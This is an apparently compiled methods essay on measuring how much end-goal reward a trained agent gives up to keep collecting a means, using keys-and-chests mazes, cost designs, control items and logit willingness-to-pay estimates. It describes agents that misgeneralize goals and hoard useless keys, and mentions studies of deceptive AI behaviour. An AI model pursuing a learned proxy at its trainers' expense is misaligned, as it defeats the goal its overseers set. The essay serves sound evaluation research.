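# Measuring how much end-goal performance an agent sacrifices to keep acquiring a means

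## Ends, means and why the cost of a means is informative

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal or a game-playing program. Agents spend much of their effort getting things that help them reach a goal, and an observer often cannot tell whether an agent also values those things for themselves. Someone who works long hours for money may want what it buys or may have come to like having it, and both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. One way to learn more is to raise the cost of the thing step by step and record how much of the goal the agent gives up before it stops collecting. Animal researchers and economists have used similar methods for decades, and the same idea applies to artificial agents.

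### Two kinds of worth

An agent's end goal is what its trainers score it on or train it for. A means is something that helps the agent reach that goal. The essay *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* imagines a baker who cares only about one chocolate cake and finds no cocoa in the cupboard. The baker now wants cocoa, but only as far as it helps with the cake.

A means can have both use value and intrinsic value. Its use value is the gain in end-goal performance that it can be expected to bring, including its worth as a reserve. Its intrinsic value is the worth that an agent's choices give it beyond anything the agent expects it to bring. Moral philosophers usually use "intrinsic value" for what is good in itself, regardless of who is choosing. Here the term describes only one agent's choices and implies nothing about whether that agent feels or is aware of anything.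 The same thing may have both kinds of value, as the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* points out.

For example, suppose an agent in a small maze earns 10 points for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Three chests remain. If the agent holds two keys and there is only one more in the maze, that key has a use value of 10 points, because the last chest stays shut without it. If the agent already holds three keys and no more chests can appear, a fourth key is surplus and has a use value of zero. The agent can still get the surplus key by giving up *c* points.

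### How training can leave an agent valuing a means

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Trainers who want a program to open chests reward it for opening them. They do not write the goal into the program, and the reward can shape behaviour only in situations that come up during training. If keys are scarce in every training maze, a program that goes after every key it sees will behave almost the same as one that fetches keys only when a chest needs them. The two programs will earn nearly the same reward, so the reward will do little to favour one over the other during training.

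Training may even favour the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue that a stand-in for the real goal tends to be easier to learn, either because the program can recognise it by simpler features or because it turns up more often than the reward does. They compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced humans who care more about food and love. Keys are such a stand-in for chests, and in their mazes, agents rewarded only for opening chests went out of their way to collect more keys than they could use.

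A system can also come to value a means as an end by learning its reward from human choices, because people choose means as well as ends. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which is true, and may treat vegetables as valuable in themselves when Alice only wants to be healthy. Common methods of learning a reward from choices make this mistake, and Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst possible performance. This is a practical reason to look for weak intrinsic values as well as strong ones.

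### Making the key useless

The obvious way to check whether an agent wants a key only as a means is to make the key useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example of people giving up a means that no longer serves its end. They do not usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate when they know the supermarket has run out.

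Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the check into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also certain to bring about the outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. In the maze, the experimenter would make the chests open without keys and then see whether the agent still fetches keys. Ward and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour under such interventions reveal what the agent intends, assuming that the agent does the best thing available in every altered environment and chooses one course over another only when it is strictly better for the agent.

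If a surplus key is useless but taking it doesn't lower the agent's score, an agent that cares only about chests has no reason to leave it. The agent may keep picking up keys because training made that a habit or because they lie on its way, and an observer who counts this as evidence that it values keys intrinsically will be wrong.

Counting how often an agent acquires a means can reveal little about how strongly it is drawn to that means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes towards a goal square. When they removed the door that a key would have opened, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When the maze had two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.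 Arghal and colleagues interpret the second figure as a bias towards the key, and they may well be right. But picking up the key required no extra steps, and even a slight preference can decide between two equally good paths. The 67.3% rate could come from a strong attachment to keys in a model that makes many navigation errors, or from a very slight attachment.

When a means stops being useful, a fall in how often an agent uses it is easier to interpret than continued use. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made a permitted shortcut useless, and its rate of use across ten language models fell by 7.6 percentage points. This suggests that the models had used the shortcut partly because it was useful, though the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

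In practice, an agent can collect few keys without losing some reward, because fetching one takes time and many training methods give less weight to later rewards. Langosco and colleagues note that collecting surplus keys lowers an agent's return for this reason. An agent that walks past a supposedly free key may therefore be avoiding a small loss of reward that the experimenter did not intend.

### Making the key costly

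Deliberately deducting *c* points for taking the surplus key removes the tie. An agent that places no value on the key then does strictly worse by taking it, so it should refuse whenever *c* is above zero. Similarly, a baker who smashes the eggs while rushing to the shop for cocoa has made the cake harder to bake. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* draws the general lesson that the pursuit of a mere means has implicit limits: it should not wreck the other things that the end depends on. An agent that wants keys only to open chests will not knowingly give up more value in chests than the key can bring back. If it does, it is acting as if the key had some further value.

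Suppose that three agents know that the surplus key is useless, choose without wavering, and differ only in the intrinsic value they give it.

| Intrinsic value of the key | Key is free | Key costs 1 point | Key costs 5 points | Highest charge at which the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | takes it or leaves it | refuses | refuses | 0 points at most |
| 0.5 points | takes it | refuses | refuses | just under 0.5 points |
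| 8 points | takes it | takes it | takes it | just under 8 points |

When a key is free, the last two agents act the same way, and the agent that places no intrinsic value on keys may too. Charging for keys distinguishes the agents and also shows how much end-goal performance each one sacrifices. An agent that takes surplus keys at half a point each gives up the worth of one chest for every twenty keys, while at 8 points each it gives up the worth of four chests for every five keys.

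Real agents don't always make the same choice under the same conditions, so measuring how much they will sacrifice requires a threshold. The accepted sacrifice is the largest loss of end-goal performance at which the agent still takes the means at least half the time.

Measuring how many points an agent gives up to keep acquiring a means is useful because value has no natural scale. As Marklund and colleagues note in their formal work, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change an agent's preferences between courses of action. Reporting that an agent values keys "at 3" is therefore uninformative until we also know how much it values chests. The points it gives up to keep collecting keys provide that comparison in the quantity the trainers care about.

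The number of chest points an agent gives up to get keys shows only how much it values keys relative to those points. Suppose two agents are equally attached to keys, but one gives half as much weight to points from chests when it makes choices. That agent is willing to give up twice as many points for the same keys. A large sacrifice can therefore mean that an agent values keys highly or that it values chests little, and the loss to the trainers is the same either way.

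The number of points an agent will give up for a key doesn't by itself show whether it values keys intrinsically. If a key opens an otherwise closed chest worth 10 points, an agent with no intrinsic value for keys should give up as many as 10 points for it, and an agent with an intrinsic value of half a point per key should give up as many as 10.5. That difference is easy to miss. With a surplus key, which opens no further chest, the limits are 0 and 0.5, so any sacrifice suggests that the agent values the key itself. A good test therefore offers a useless key that the agent must give up points to get, and most of the difficulty lies in making sure the agent has registered that the key is useless.

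### What else can produce a positive price

Say that an agent pays half a point for a surplus key. Intrinsic value would explain it, and so would usefulness, mistaken beliefs or noise. In the simplest account the agent takes the key whenever

*w* + *u* + *b* > *c*,

where *w* is the intrinsic value, *u* the true use value and *b* the amount by which the agent overrates that use. The charge at which its choice flips is the sum of the three. The experimenter sees the sum and wants *w*.

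A key that looks surplus may still be useful. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that another chest will turn up and the agent will have no other key for it, a spare is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points as a reserve. An agent that cares only about chests would be right to give up that many points for it.

An agent will give up the same half point in a maze where no further chest can appear if it mistakenly believes there is still a one-in-twenty chance of one. It is then wrong about the maze, but its goal is exactly the one its trainers intended. Ward and colleagues stress that intention depends on belief, using an old example from philosophy. A man on his way to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know whom he was hitting. *Model Incrimination* makes the corresponding point about AI systems, that a worrying action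 can come from confusion.

Such errors are common enough to take seriously. In mazes without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the language model's internal activity, the map on which the model seemed to be acting. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. This figure is rough, because the classifier labelled only around 70% of the cells correctly, and some of the errors in the reconstructed map may come from the classifier rather than the model. To explain why the model took useless keys, Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a false expectation that the key will help, or a tendency to seek keys that no longer depends on any expectation. The number of keys taken is consistent with both explanations.

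Choice noise is variation in choices that is not caused by differences in value. Many trained programs draw their actions at random from a set of probabilities, so they can respond differently to the same offer. Suppose that an agent gives the surplus key no value, but choice noise leads it to take the key on 40% of offers at a charge of half a point. Because its true rate is below one half, it should not count as paying. But in ten offers, it has about a 37% chance of taking the key at least five times, in which case the experimenter will record an accepted price of at least half a point. An agent that decided every offer by a fair coin toss would take the key half the time at any charge, so its accepted price would be the highest charge on the list.

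## Making a means costly by degrees

To measure how much an agent will give up for a key, an experimenter needs a penalty that can be raised in small, known steps. Animal researchers have devised many. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, an article on farm animal welfare, lists squeezing through a narrow gap, walking down a long corridor, pushing a weighted door, crossing a water bath or an electric grid, and pecking a switch many times for each reward. If the agent is a program in a maze, the experimenter can lengthen the route to the key, deduct points, make the agent give up another reward, expose it to a risk or limit how much it can carry. The experimenter can compare these penalties by working out how much each one reduces end-goal performance.

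### Extra steps

The simplest way to make the key harder to acquire is to move it away from the agent's best route. The experimenter then counts *d*, the number of extra steps needed to fetch it. Extra steps reduce the agent's reward because many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor *g*, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent has to wait. The closer *g* is to one, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with *g* close to zero short-sighted.

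Suppose the agent would open a chest worth *R* points on step *t*. At the start, that reward counts for *R* × *g^(t − 1)*. If the agent makes a detour of *d* steps before opening the chest, the reward counts for *R* × *g^(t + d − 1)*. The detour has multiplied it by *g^d*, so the share lost is

1 − *g^d*.

This share is the same however far away the chest is. A 20-step detour reduces the value of the later reward by about 18% at *g* = 0.99 and about 2% at *g* = 0.999. If the detour delays several chests, the agent loses that share of each. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives the rule of thumb that rewards stop mattering much beyond roughly 1/(1 − *g*) steps. That is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so a 20-step delay matters far more at the lower discount factor.

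When the discount factor is very close to one, an agent loses little reward by hoarding. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a keys-and-chests maze with a discount factor of 0.999 and at most 128 steps per episode, or run through the maze. Some of the mazes contain ten keys and three chests. The episode ends when the agent has opened three chests, so every surplus key that takes extra steps delays at least the last chest. But an agent that spends 35 steps collecting seven surplus keys just before the last chest loses only about 3.4% of that chest's reward. Even a delay of 128 steps would reduce the reward by only about 12% through discounting. To make the agent lose more through distance alone, an experimenter would have to train it with a lower discount factor or make the detour long enough to reach the time limit.

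A time limit penalizes extra steps much less gradually. Some trainers use no discount factor and add up all the rewards within a fixed number of steps, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes. A detour then has no effect on the total unless it makes the agent miss a chest. If the limit is 128 steps and the agent would otherwise open its last chest on step 100, it can take a detour of up to 28 steps without losing any reward, but one more step loses it 10 points. An experimenter trying to measure a sacrifice of half a point will learn very little from such a maze.

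The loss in reward becomes gradual again if the agent doesn't know when the episode will end. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that the agent should then weight the reward at each step by the chance that the episode lasts that long. Suppose an episode is equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 100. Delaying a 10-point chest from step 10 to step 30 lowers the chance of reaching it from 91% to 71%, and delaying it from step 60 to step 80 lowers the chance from 41% to 21%. Both delays lower the expected reward by 2 points, but that is 22% of it for the early delay and 49% for the late one. The experimenter therefore has to calculate the loss separately for each position of the key.

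All of these conversions assume that the agent responds to the number of steps. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found reasons to doubt that it responds only to that. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. In an example maze, lengthening the path to the cheese without changing its straight-line distance made the network far less likely to pursue it. Mini and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance also mattered, although an optimal agent would generally consider only the steps. Their evidence for this is correlational and fairly weak. A statistical model of 5,239 runs predicted the network's choices with 82.4% accuracy, and leaving out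 the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered this only to 81.7%.

If they are right, a key just behind a wall may seem easier to reach than it is. An experimenter can test this by moving the walls while keeping the key in place, and then moving the key while keeping the path length the same.

A long route can also attract an agent for reasons unrelated to the key. It may pass other useful objects, or the trainers may have given the agent a bonus for visiting new squares. Animal researchers face a similar problem when they use effort to measure how much an animal wants something. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* notes that animals with plenty of time and dull housing may find pressing a lever rewarding in itself. Their effort then overstates how much they want what the lever gives them.

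### Points, rival rewards, risk and carrying capacity

Deducting *c* points lowers the score by *c*, so the only conversion needed is a correction for timing. If the agent loses 1 point now and opens a 10-point chest 50 steps later, the chest counts for only about 6 points at *g* = 0.99, and the deduction is about a sixth of that.

The agent may have no way of knowing about the penalty. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze, the agent's input shows the walls, its own position, the keys, the chests and its inventory, but not its score. Deducting points after training therefore changes the experimenter's records but not the agent's behaviour. The maze has to display the penalty, perhaps as a floor colour, and the agent has to learn during training how many points it loses for each colour.

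An experimenter can tell a language model in words how much it must give up to get a means. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) used a game in which a model picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but is told that picking 3 also brings pain of a stated intensity. A model that picks 2 to avoid the pain gives up one point. That experiment varied the pain and kept the number of points lost fixed, whereas a key test keeps the key the same and varies the points lost. The prompt also gave the model the goal of maximising points, so a model that refuses to give up points may be following the prompt, and it might give up more without that instruction.

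The experimenter can make the agent give up a rival reward instead of deducting points. Suppose a corridor forks, with a key at one end and a coin worth *c* points at the other, and a gate closes behind the agent so that it can reach only one of them. If the agent would certainly have collected the coin, it gives up *c* points by choosing the key. If it collects a 5-point coin in only 80% of runs when the coin is the only item, it gives up 4 points on average. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar layout from animal research, a T-shaped maze with a small reward in one arm and a larger one behind a barrier in the other.

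The agent's choice may depend on how well it recognises the coin, or on which side the coin is. The cheese-seeking network, for example, is drawn to the top-right corner. Swapping the key and the coin between the two ends will expose a habit tied to a place.

The experimenter can add risk by putting a trap on the way to the key. The trap ends the episode with probability *q*, and the agent then keeps the points it has earned but loses everything it would have earned afterwards. The expected loss is therefore *q* times the remaining reward. At a 5% risk, this is 0.5 points when one 10-point chest remains and 1.5 points when three remain.

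*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) relates delay to risk by interpreting the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues for one more step. On this interpretation, a 20-step detour at *g* = 0.99 is equivalent to an 18% chance of losing all later reward. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines discounting with survival risk by multiplying the discount factor by the probability of surviving each step. It also shows that adding a constant to every step's reward gives the agent an extra incentive to survive, so the constant can change its behavior when episodes can end early. For example, if an agent earns 0.1 points per step and a trap would cut off 50 steps, the agent stands to lose 5 points in addition to any reward from the chests.

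Small risks are hard to learn from experience. An agent that passes a 2% trap ten times has about an 82% chance of coming to no harm, and it may then treat the route as safe. It will appear willing to sacrifice a lot for the key when it is unaware of the danger. Animals and people may also seek or avoid risk for its own sake. The experimenter should record the expected loss as the sacrifice, because the outcome of any single run depends mostly on luck.

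When carrying capacity is limited, a surplus key can reduce the agent's reward by displacing something useful. Suppose an agent can carry two items and needs two red keys to open the last two chests. If it carries a useless blue key, it has room for only one red key and must come back for the other. If the return trip delays the last chest by 20 steps, the agent loses 18% of that chest's reward at *g* = 0.99. If a gate has closed and the agent can't come back, it loses the whole reward. Capacity changes only in whole items, so the experimenter makes finer adjustments to the loss by varying the length of the return trip or the value of the displaced item.

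This sacrifice is easy to confuse with poor planning. An agent may fill its bag with whatever it finds first because it hasn't learned that the bag can be full. Displaying the bag's contents can also lead an agent to lose reward. Langosco and colleagues observed that their agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. That agent lost a lot of reward, but it wasn't giving up that reward for another key, because the keys in the display couldn't be collected.

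The table gives settings that charge an agent about 1 point when one 10-point chest remains within easy reach.

| Cost | What the experimenter varies | Setting that costs about 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | length of the detour | 10 or 11 steps at *g* = 0.99; about 105 steps at *g* = 0.999 |
| Deduction | points the agent pays for the key | 1 point |
| Rival reward | value of the coin the agent gives up | a 1-point coin |
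| Risk | chance that the episode ends | 10% |
| Carrying capacity | worth of the item left behind | a tool that raises the chance of opening the chest by 10 percentage points |

Using more than one kind of sacrifice provides a check, because each kind has different weaknesses. If an agent will give up no more than about 0.8 points for the key, whether through deductions, coins or risk, it probably values the key at about that much. If the same agent walks 60 extra steps for a key at *g* = 0.99, giving up 4.5 points, it probably doesn't account for distance properly.

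### What a purely instrumental agent would pay

A purely instrumental agent, which wants keys only for opening chests, should pay up to the key's use value. Let *V*(with) be the best score the agent can expect when it holds the key, before paying anything, and *V*(without) the best score it can expect when it doesn't. Taking the key at a charge of *c* is worthwhile when *V*(with) − *c* is at least *V*(without), so the highest price the agent should pay is

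*V*(with) − *V*(without).

If a spare key has a 20% chance of opening another 10-point chest that would otherwise stay closed, it is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points as a reserve. Giving up as many as 2 points for it is therefore rational. Economists call this option value. In four runs out of five, the agent will not use the key, and someone watching one of those runs might think the trade foolish.

Each additional spare key is worth less than the one before. Suppose two more chests might appear, each with an independent 20% chance. The probability that at least one appears is 36%, and the probability that both do is 4%, so at 10 points per chest, the first spare key is worth 3.6 points and the second adds only 0.4. An agent that gives up 3 points for one spare key may be sensible, but giving up another 3 for a second would need some other explanation.

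Option value also falls sharply if the agent can wait. Suppose the agent can go back for the spare key once a chest appears, which delays opening the chest by 20 steps. Taking the key now avoids losing 18% of a 10-point chest that has a 0.2 chance of appearing, so it is worth 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 points, compared with 2 points when the offer is final. An experimenter who forgets to remove declined keys will set the benchmark at 2 points instead of 0.36, and may miss an intrinsic value of a point or more.

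For small mazes, a computer can calculate the benchmark exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a program that does most of this calculation for their keys-and-chests maze. It finds the shortest path between every pair of objects, then lists every order in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests, with a key in hand before each chest. A maze with ten of one object and three of the other has 21,600 such orders. For each order, the program adds up the steps, discards any chest the agent would reach after step 128, and discounts the remaining rewards. The best total is the highest possible score, and an agent's shortfall from it is called its regret.

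To turn this into a benchmark for a key, the experimenter solves the maze once with the key already in the agent's inventory and once with the key removed. The difference in end-goal performance is the key's use value. If getting the key requires a detour, the experimenter can instead compare the best route that includes the key with the best route that skips it.

This calculation can show that apparent hoarding is good planning. Suppose two 10-point chests remain, and an agent with *g* = 0.99 needs a key for each. It could take one key, open a chest on step 10, go back for the other key and open the other chest on step 40, for a discounted total of 15.9 points. Collecting both keys first raises that total to 16.7, because the agent opens the chests on steps 14 and 24. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about their maze, where a brief detour for several keys can be optimal if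 it lets the agent open later chests sooner.

When a maze contains hidden information, the benchmark should be the best average score an agent can get without that information. In the example of the spare key with a 20% chance of being useful, suppose the charge is 1 point. A solver that knew the future would buy the key only when a chest was going to appear, and would gain 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points on average. An agent without foresight does best by buying the key every time, for an average gain of 1 point. Measured against the all-knowing solver, this agent would fall short by an average of 0.8 points per run, even though it made the best choices available to it.

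Many environments are too large to solve for the best possible score, and the agent's own best run can be a misleading substitute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version of this benchmark to estimate regret during training, and it worked poorly in the keys-and-chests maze because agents seldom achieved a high score there by chance. It would also fail to show how much performance an agent sacrifices if the agent always fetches the surplus key. Its best run would already include the detour, so its measured loss would be close to zero. A separate agent rewarded in training for performing well in the test mazes would provide a better comparison.

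The same solver can also predict what an agent with a known intrinsic value would do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a possible wrong goal that gives a reward of 1 − *η* for each key and *η* for each chest, with *η* between 0 and 1. If *η* is 0.95 and a chest is worth 10 points, a key is worth about half a point. At *g* = 0.999, an agent with that goal and one chest left would walk roughly 50 extra steps for a single key. Most detours in their 13-by-13 mazes are probably shorter than that, so the agent would collect nearly every key it could reach. A very weak intrinsic value can therefore look strong when each extra step reduces the reward only slightly. Experimenters can run this calculation beforehand to check whether their chosen settings would distinguish a weak intrinsic value from a strong one.

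### Control conditions

The benchmark is how much end-goal performance a perfect agent would give up to keep acquiring the means, but no real agent is perfect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises studies of deceptive behaviour in AI systems for treating any departure from ideal behaviour as a finding, since randomness alone will produce some departures. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, where researchers seldom asked how often an impressive sign would occur by chance. In a key test, giving up slightly more than the benchmark is therefore not enough to show intrinsic value. The experimenter also needs to know how much the same agent gives up when intrinsic value can't be the reason.

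A sham item helps to answer this. It is an object that never had any use, such as a grey disc, and the agent can get it by making the same sacrifices as for the key. It should be as conspicuous as the key and appear as often during training, or the agent may treat it differently just because it is new. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a similar control in experiments by Mason and co-workers, who made farmed mink push increasingly heavy doors to reach food, a nest box, toys, swimming water and other resources, with one door leading only to an empty space. Any weight a mink pushes to enter the empty space reflects curiosity, habit or restlessness, so it serves as a baseline for the other resources.

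To test whether the agent responds to costs at all, the experiment should include a neutral item that the agent has a known reason to take, such as a coin worth 2 points. The agent should stop taking the coin when the charge passes 2 points. If it still takes the coin at 8 points, then taking a key at 8 points doesn't show that it values keys in particular. Mao and colleagues, who tested whether agents kept helping a partner as a widening desert made help more costly, argue that such a comparison is essential. They had not yet run it, so they drew no conclusions about their agents' motives.

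The experimenter should also offer the key when it is useful. *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* studied turkeys pushing weighted doors to reach different floor coverings, and used access to feed as the standard of comparison because turkeys certainly value feed. A key that opens a 10-point chest plays the same role. An agent that gives up as many as 9 points for this key but only 1 point for a surplus key has clearly registered the difference. If it gives up 4 points for each, it is probably acting out of habit or has failed to notice that one of them is useless. The turkeys could stay as long as they liked after pushing the door, so the researchers also had to record how long they stayed after each push. Offering one key at a time avoids this problem.

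Some offers should give the agent points for taking the key instead of deducting them. Otherwise, the experimenter can't distinguish an agent that is indifferent to keys from one that avoids them, because both will refuse. An indifferent agent will take the key for any bonus, while a reluctant one will take it only if the bonus is large enough. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* notes that tests of what animals will work for can likewise measure how strongly they want to avoid something. Bonuses also show whether an agent's errors fall evenly on both sides of zero points.

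The order of the offers should be random. If the charge goes up after every purchase, as in the progressive-ratio schedules that animal researchers use, the highest charges always come last. By then the agent may have fewer chests left to open, and a language model will have all its earlier answers in its context. Positions and labels should be random too. In the prompt from *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, the penalty always goes with the number 3, so a model that prefers some digits to others could appear to be responding to pain.

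Wording also affects language models more broadly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating an alarming test with the same conflict under an innocuous cover story, such as a choice between two desserts. Arghal and colleagues suspected that the model associated keys with progress in games, and an experimenter can test for this in the same way, by calling the object a "token" and explaining that it does nothing. If the model then stops sacrificing performance to get the object, the word "key" probably caused the sacrifice.

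Finally, the experimenter has to show that the agent detects the cost and that the cost affects its choices. The direct test is to offer two identical chests and attach the cost to only one of them. If the agent picks that chest half the time, it isn't responding to the cost, and any measure of how much it will give up for keys is meaningless. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reports a check of this kind, made before interpreting how nine language models traded points against stated pain or pleasure. In a version of the game with points alone, every model chose the highest-scoring option in all 50 runs. This shows that points influenced the models' choices, but not that losing one point had a different effect from losing five. The experimenter can test for that difference by varying the gap in cost between the two chests.

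### Familiar costs, unfamiliar costs and learning during the test

An agent may respond sensibly to charges only within the range it met in training. If it has never seen a charge above 5 points, it may treat 8 like 5, or ignore the charge as an unfamiliar pattern. Mao and colleagues therefore trained their agents with deserts up to 15 units wide and tested them both at new widths within that range and at widths up to 20. If an agent stops acquiring the means at a charge within the familiar range, the experimenter can have some confidence in the estimate of the most it will give up. If it still acquires the means at the highest familiar charge, the safest report is that it will give up at least that much.

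Training the agent on a wider range of charges can remove the over-collection that the experimenter wants to measure, because an agent that repeatedly loses points for surplus keys will learn to leave them alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that their standard training method produced over-collection of keys when mazes with many keys and few chests were rare, and that the problem went away once such mazes made up around 10% of training. The agent should therefore learn about charges from other objects, such as coins and chests, and meet a charge on a surplus key only in the test. This assumes that the agent will apply what it learned about those objects to keys, which the condition with a useful key can partly check.

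Learning can also continue during the test. If the program keeps updating its network, each penalty for taking a key teaches it to avoid keys. The largest penalty it will accept then falls from one offer to the next, and the average reflects how fast it learns. Bonuses for taking the key have the opposite effect. Stopping the updates helps, but some networks have a memory that carries information from step to step and lets them adapt without updates. Mao and colleagues relied on this kind of memory so their agents could adjust to deserts of new widths.

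The cleanest procedure is to restore a saved copy of the agent, with an empty memory, before each offer, so that every offer goes to the same agent in the same state. With a language model, starting a new conversation for each offer does the same thing. The agent then has to learn within one episode what the charge is and that the key is useless, so the maze or prompt must make both clear. If an agent needs several episodes to understand the offer, the experimenter can let it explore without charge and save the copy afterwards. Mason and co-workers gave their mink two days of free access to every compartment before making any doors heavier.

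## Estimating a price from choices

After the test, the experimenter has a list of offers, each with a cost and a record of whether the agent took the key. If the agent chose consistently, its accepted price would lie between the highest cost it accepted and the lowest cost it refused. Real agents sometimes refuse one cost and accept a higher one, so estimating the price requires a model of how the chance of taking the key falls as the cost rises.

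### The logit model

Economists often assume that each option's worth to a chooser has a steady part and a random part, and that the chooser picks the option with the higher total at that moment. They call this a random-utility model. For a key, the steady part is *v* − *c*, where *v* is the value the agent places on the key and *c* is the cost, both in points. For leaving the key, it is zero. Gatta, Marcucci and Scaccia (2014), in *Willingness to pay confidence interval estimation methods*, explain that if the random parts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have an exact formula, the logit model. With two options it is

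P(take) = *s*((*v* − *c*)/*t*), where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *s* is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at *x* = 0. The noise scale *t*, also in points, measures the size of the random part. An agent that follows this formula takes the key half the time when *c* = *v*, so *v* is its accepted price. *Logit* (Train, 2012) calls this the easiest and most widely used model of its kind, because the formula is explicit and easy to interpret.

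The experimenter can estimate *v* by looking at odds, which are the chance of taking the key divided by the chance of leaving it. Under the logit model, the logarithm of the odds is

*v*/*t* − *c*/*t*,

which is a straight line in *c*. A logistic regression of the choices on cost finds the line's intercept, *v*/*t*, and its slope, −1/*t*. Neither number is a price, because both depend on the noise. Dividing the intercept by the slope and changing the sign cancels *t* and leaves *v* in points. Economists call this ratio willingness to pay.

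Suppose two agents both value a surplus key at 1 point, but one makes noisier choices.

| Noise scale | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Intercept | Slope | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% | 2 | −2 | 1 point |
| *t* = 2 | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 point |

The two agents put the same price on a key and differ only in how noisily they choose. The steadier agent takes more of the free keys, so an observer who saw only those offers would think it valued keys more. When taking a key means giving up 3 points, the noisier agent takes far more, and an observer who saw only those offers would think the opposite.

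Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that the separate coefficients are hard to interpret because only their products with a scale factor, here 1/*t*, can be estimated from choices. As the noise grows without limit, the agent takes the key half the time at every cost. As the noise shrinks to zero, the agent takes every key that costs less than *v* and refuses every key that costs more. The experimenter can also estimate *v* and *t* directly. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example from EPFL, does this by fixing the cost coefficient at −1 and estimating the scale.

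The noise in this model can come from unrecorded differences between choices, even if the agent doesn't act randomly. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) interpret it this way in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They fitted logit models to language models' choices between hotel rooms, using a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers. In a maze, the unrecorded differences could be the positions of the walls or the distance to the nearest chest. If an agent always acts the same way in the same maze, the experimenter needs to test it in different mazes to see how much its choices vary, because repeating one maze fifty times only records the same choice fifty times.

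The fitted *v* includes every reason for taking the key that doesn't change with how much performance the agent sacrifices for it. So *v* = *w* + *u* + *b*, where *w* is the key's intrinsic value, *u* is its use value and *b* is any overestimate of that use value. If a key opens a 10-point chest and the estimate of *v* could plausibly be anywhere from 9.8 to 11.2, the excess over the use value, *w* + *b*, could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2. With a surplus key, the experimenter has no large use value to subtract.

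A habit of picking up any object also raises the intercept. If an agent would give up an estimated 0.3 points for a sham item and 0.8 for a surplus key, only the 0.5-point difference is specific to keys. The experimenter can estimate this difference in one regression with a separate intercept for each item and a shared slope. The difference in points is the gap between the intercepts divided by the size of the slope.

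### Ways of eliciting a price

The most direct way to collect these choices is a fixed grid, in which the agent meets every cost in the cost schedule equally often and in random order. The experimenter sees the whole curve and can check whether acceptance falls as the logit formula predicts. However, many of the offers provide little information. For a known noise scale, an offer's information about *v* is proportional to P(take) × P(leave). For the steadier agent in the table, an offer at 1 point is about 14 times as informative as an offer at 3 points, because the agent almost always refuses at 3.

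An adaptive staircase concentrates offers where they are most informative. The experimenter might start at 4 points, raise the cost by half a point after each acceptance and lower it by half a point after each refusal. The cost drifts towards the accepted price, where the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse. Because most offers are close together, the staircase gives poor estimates of the slope and the noise. An agent with a memory could also learn that refusing a key lowers the cost of the next one. Restoring a saved copy of the agent before each offer prevents this.

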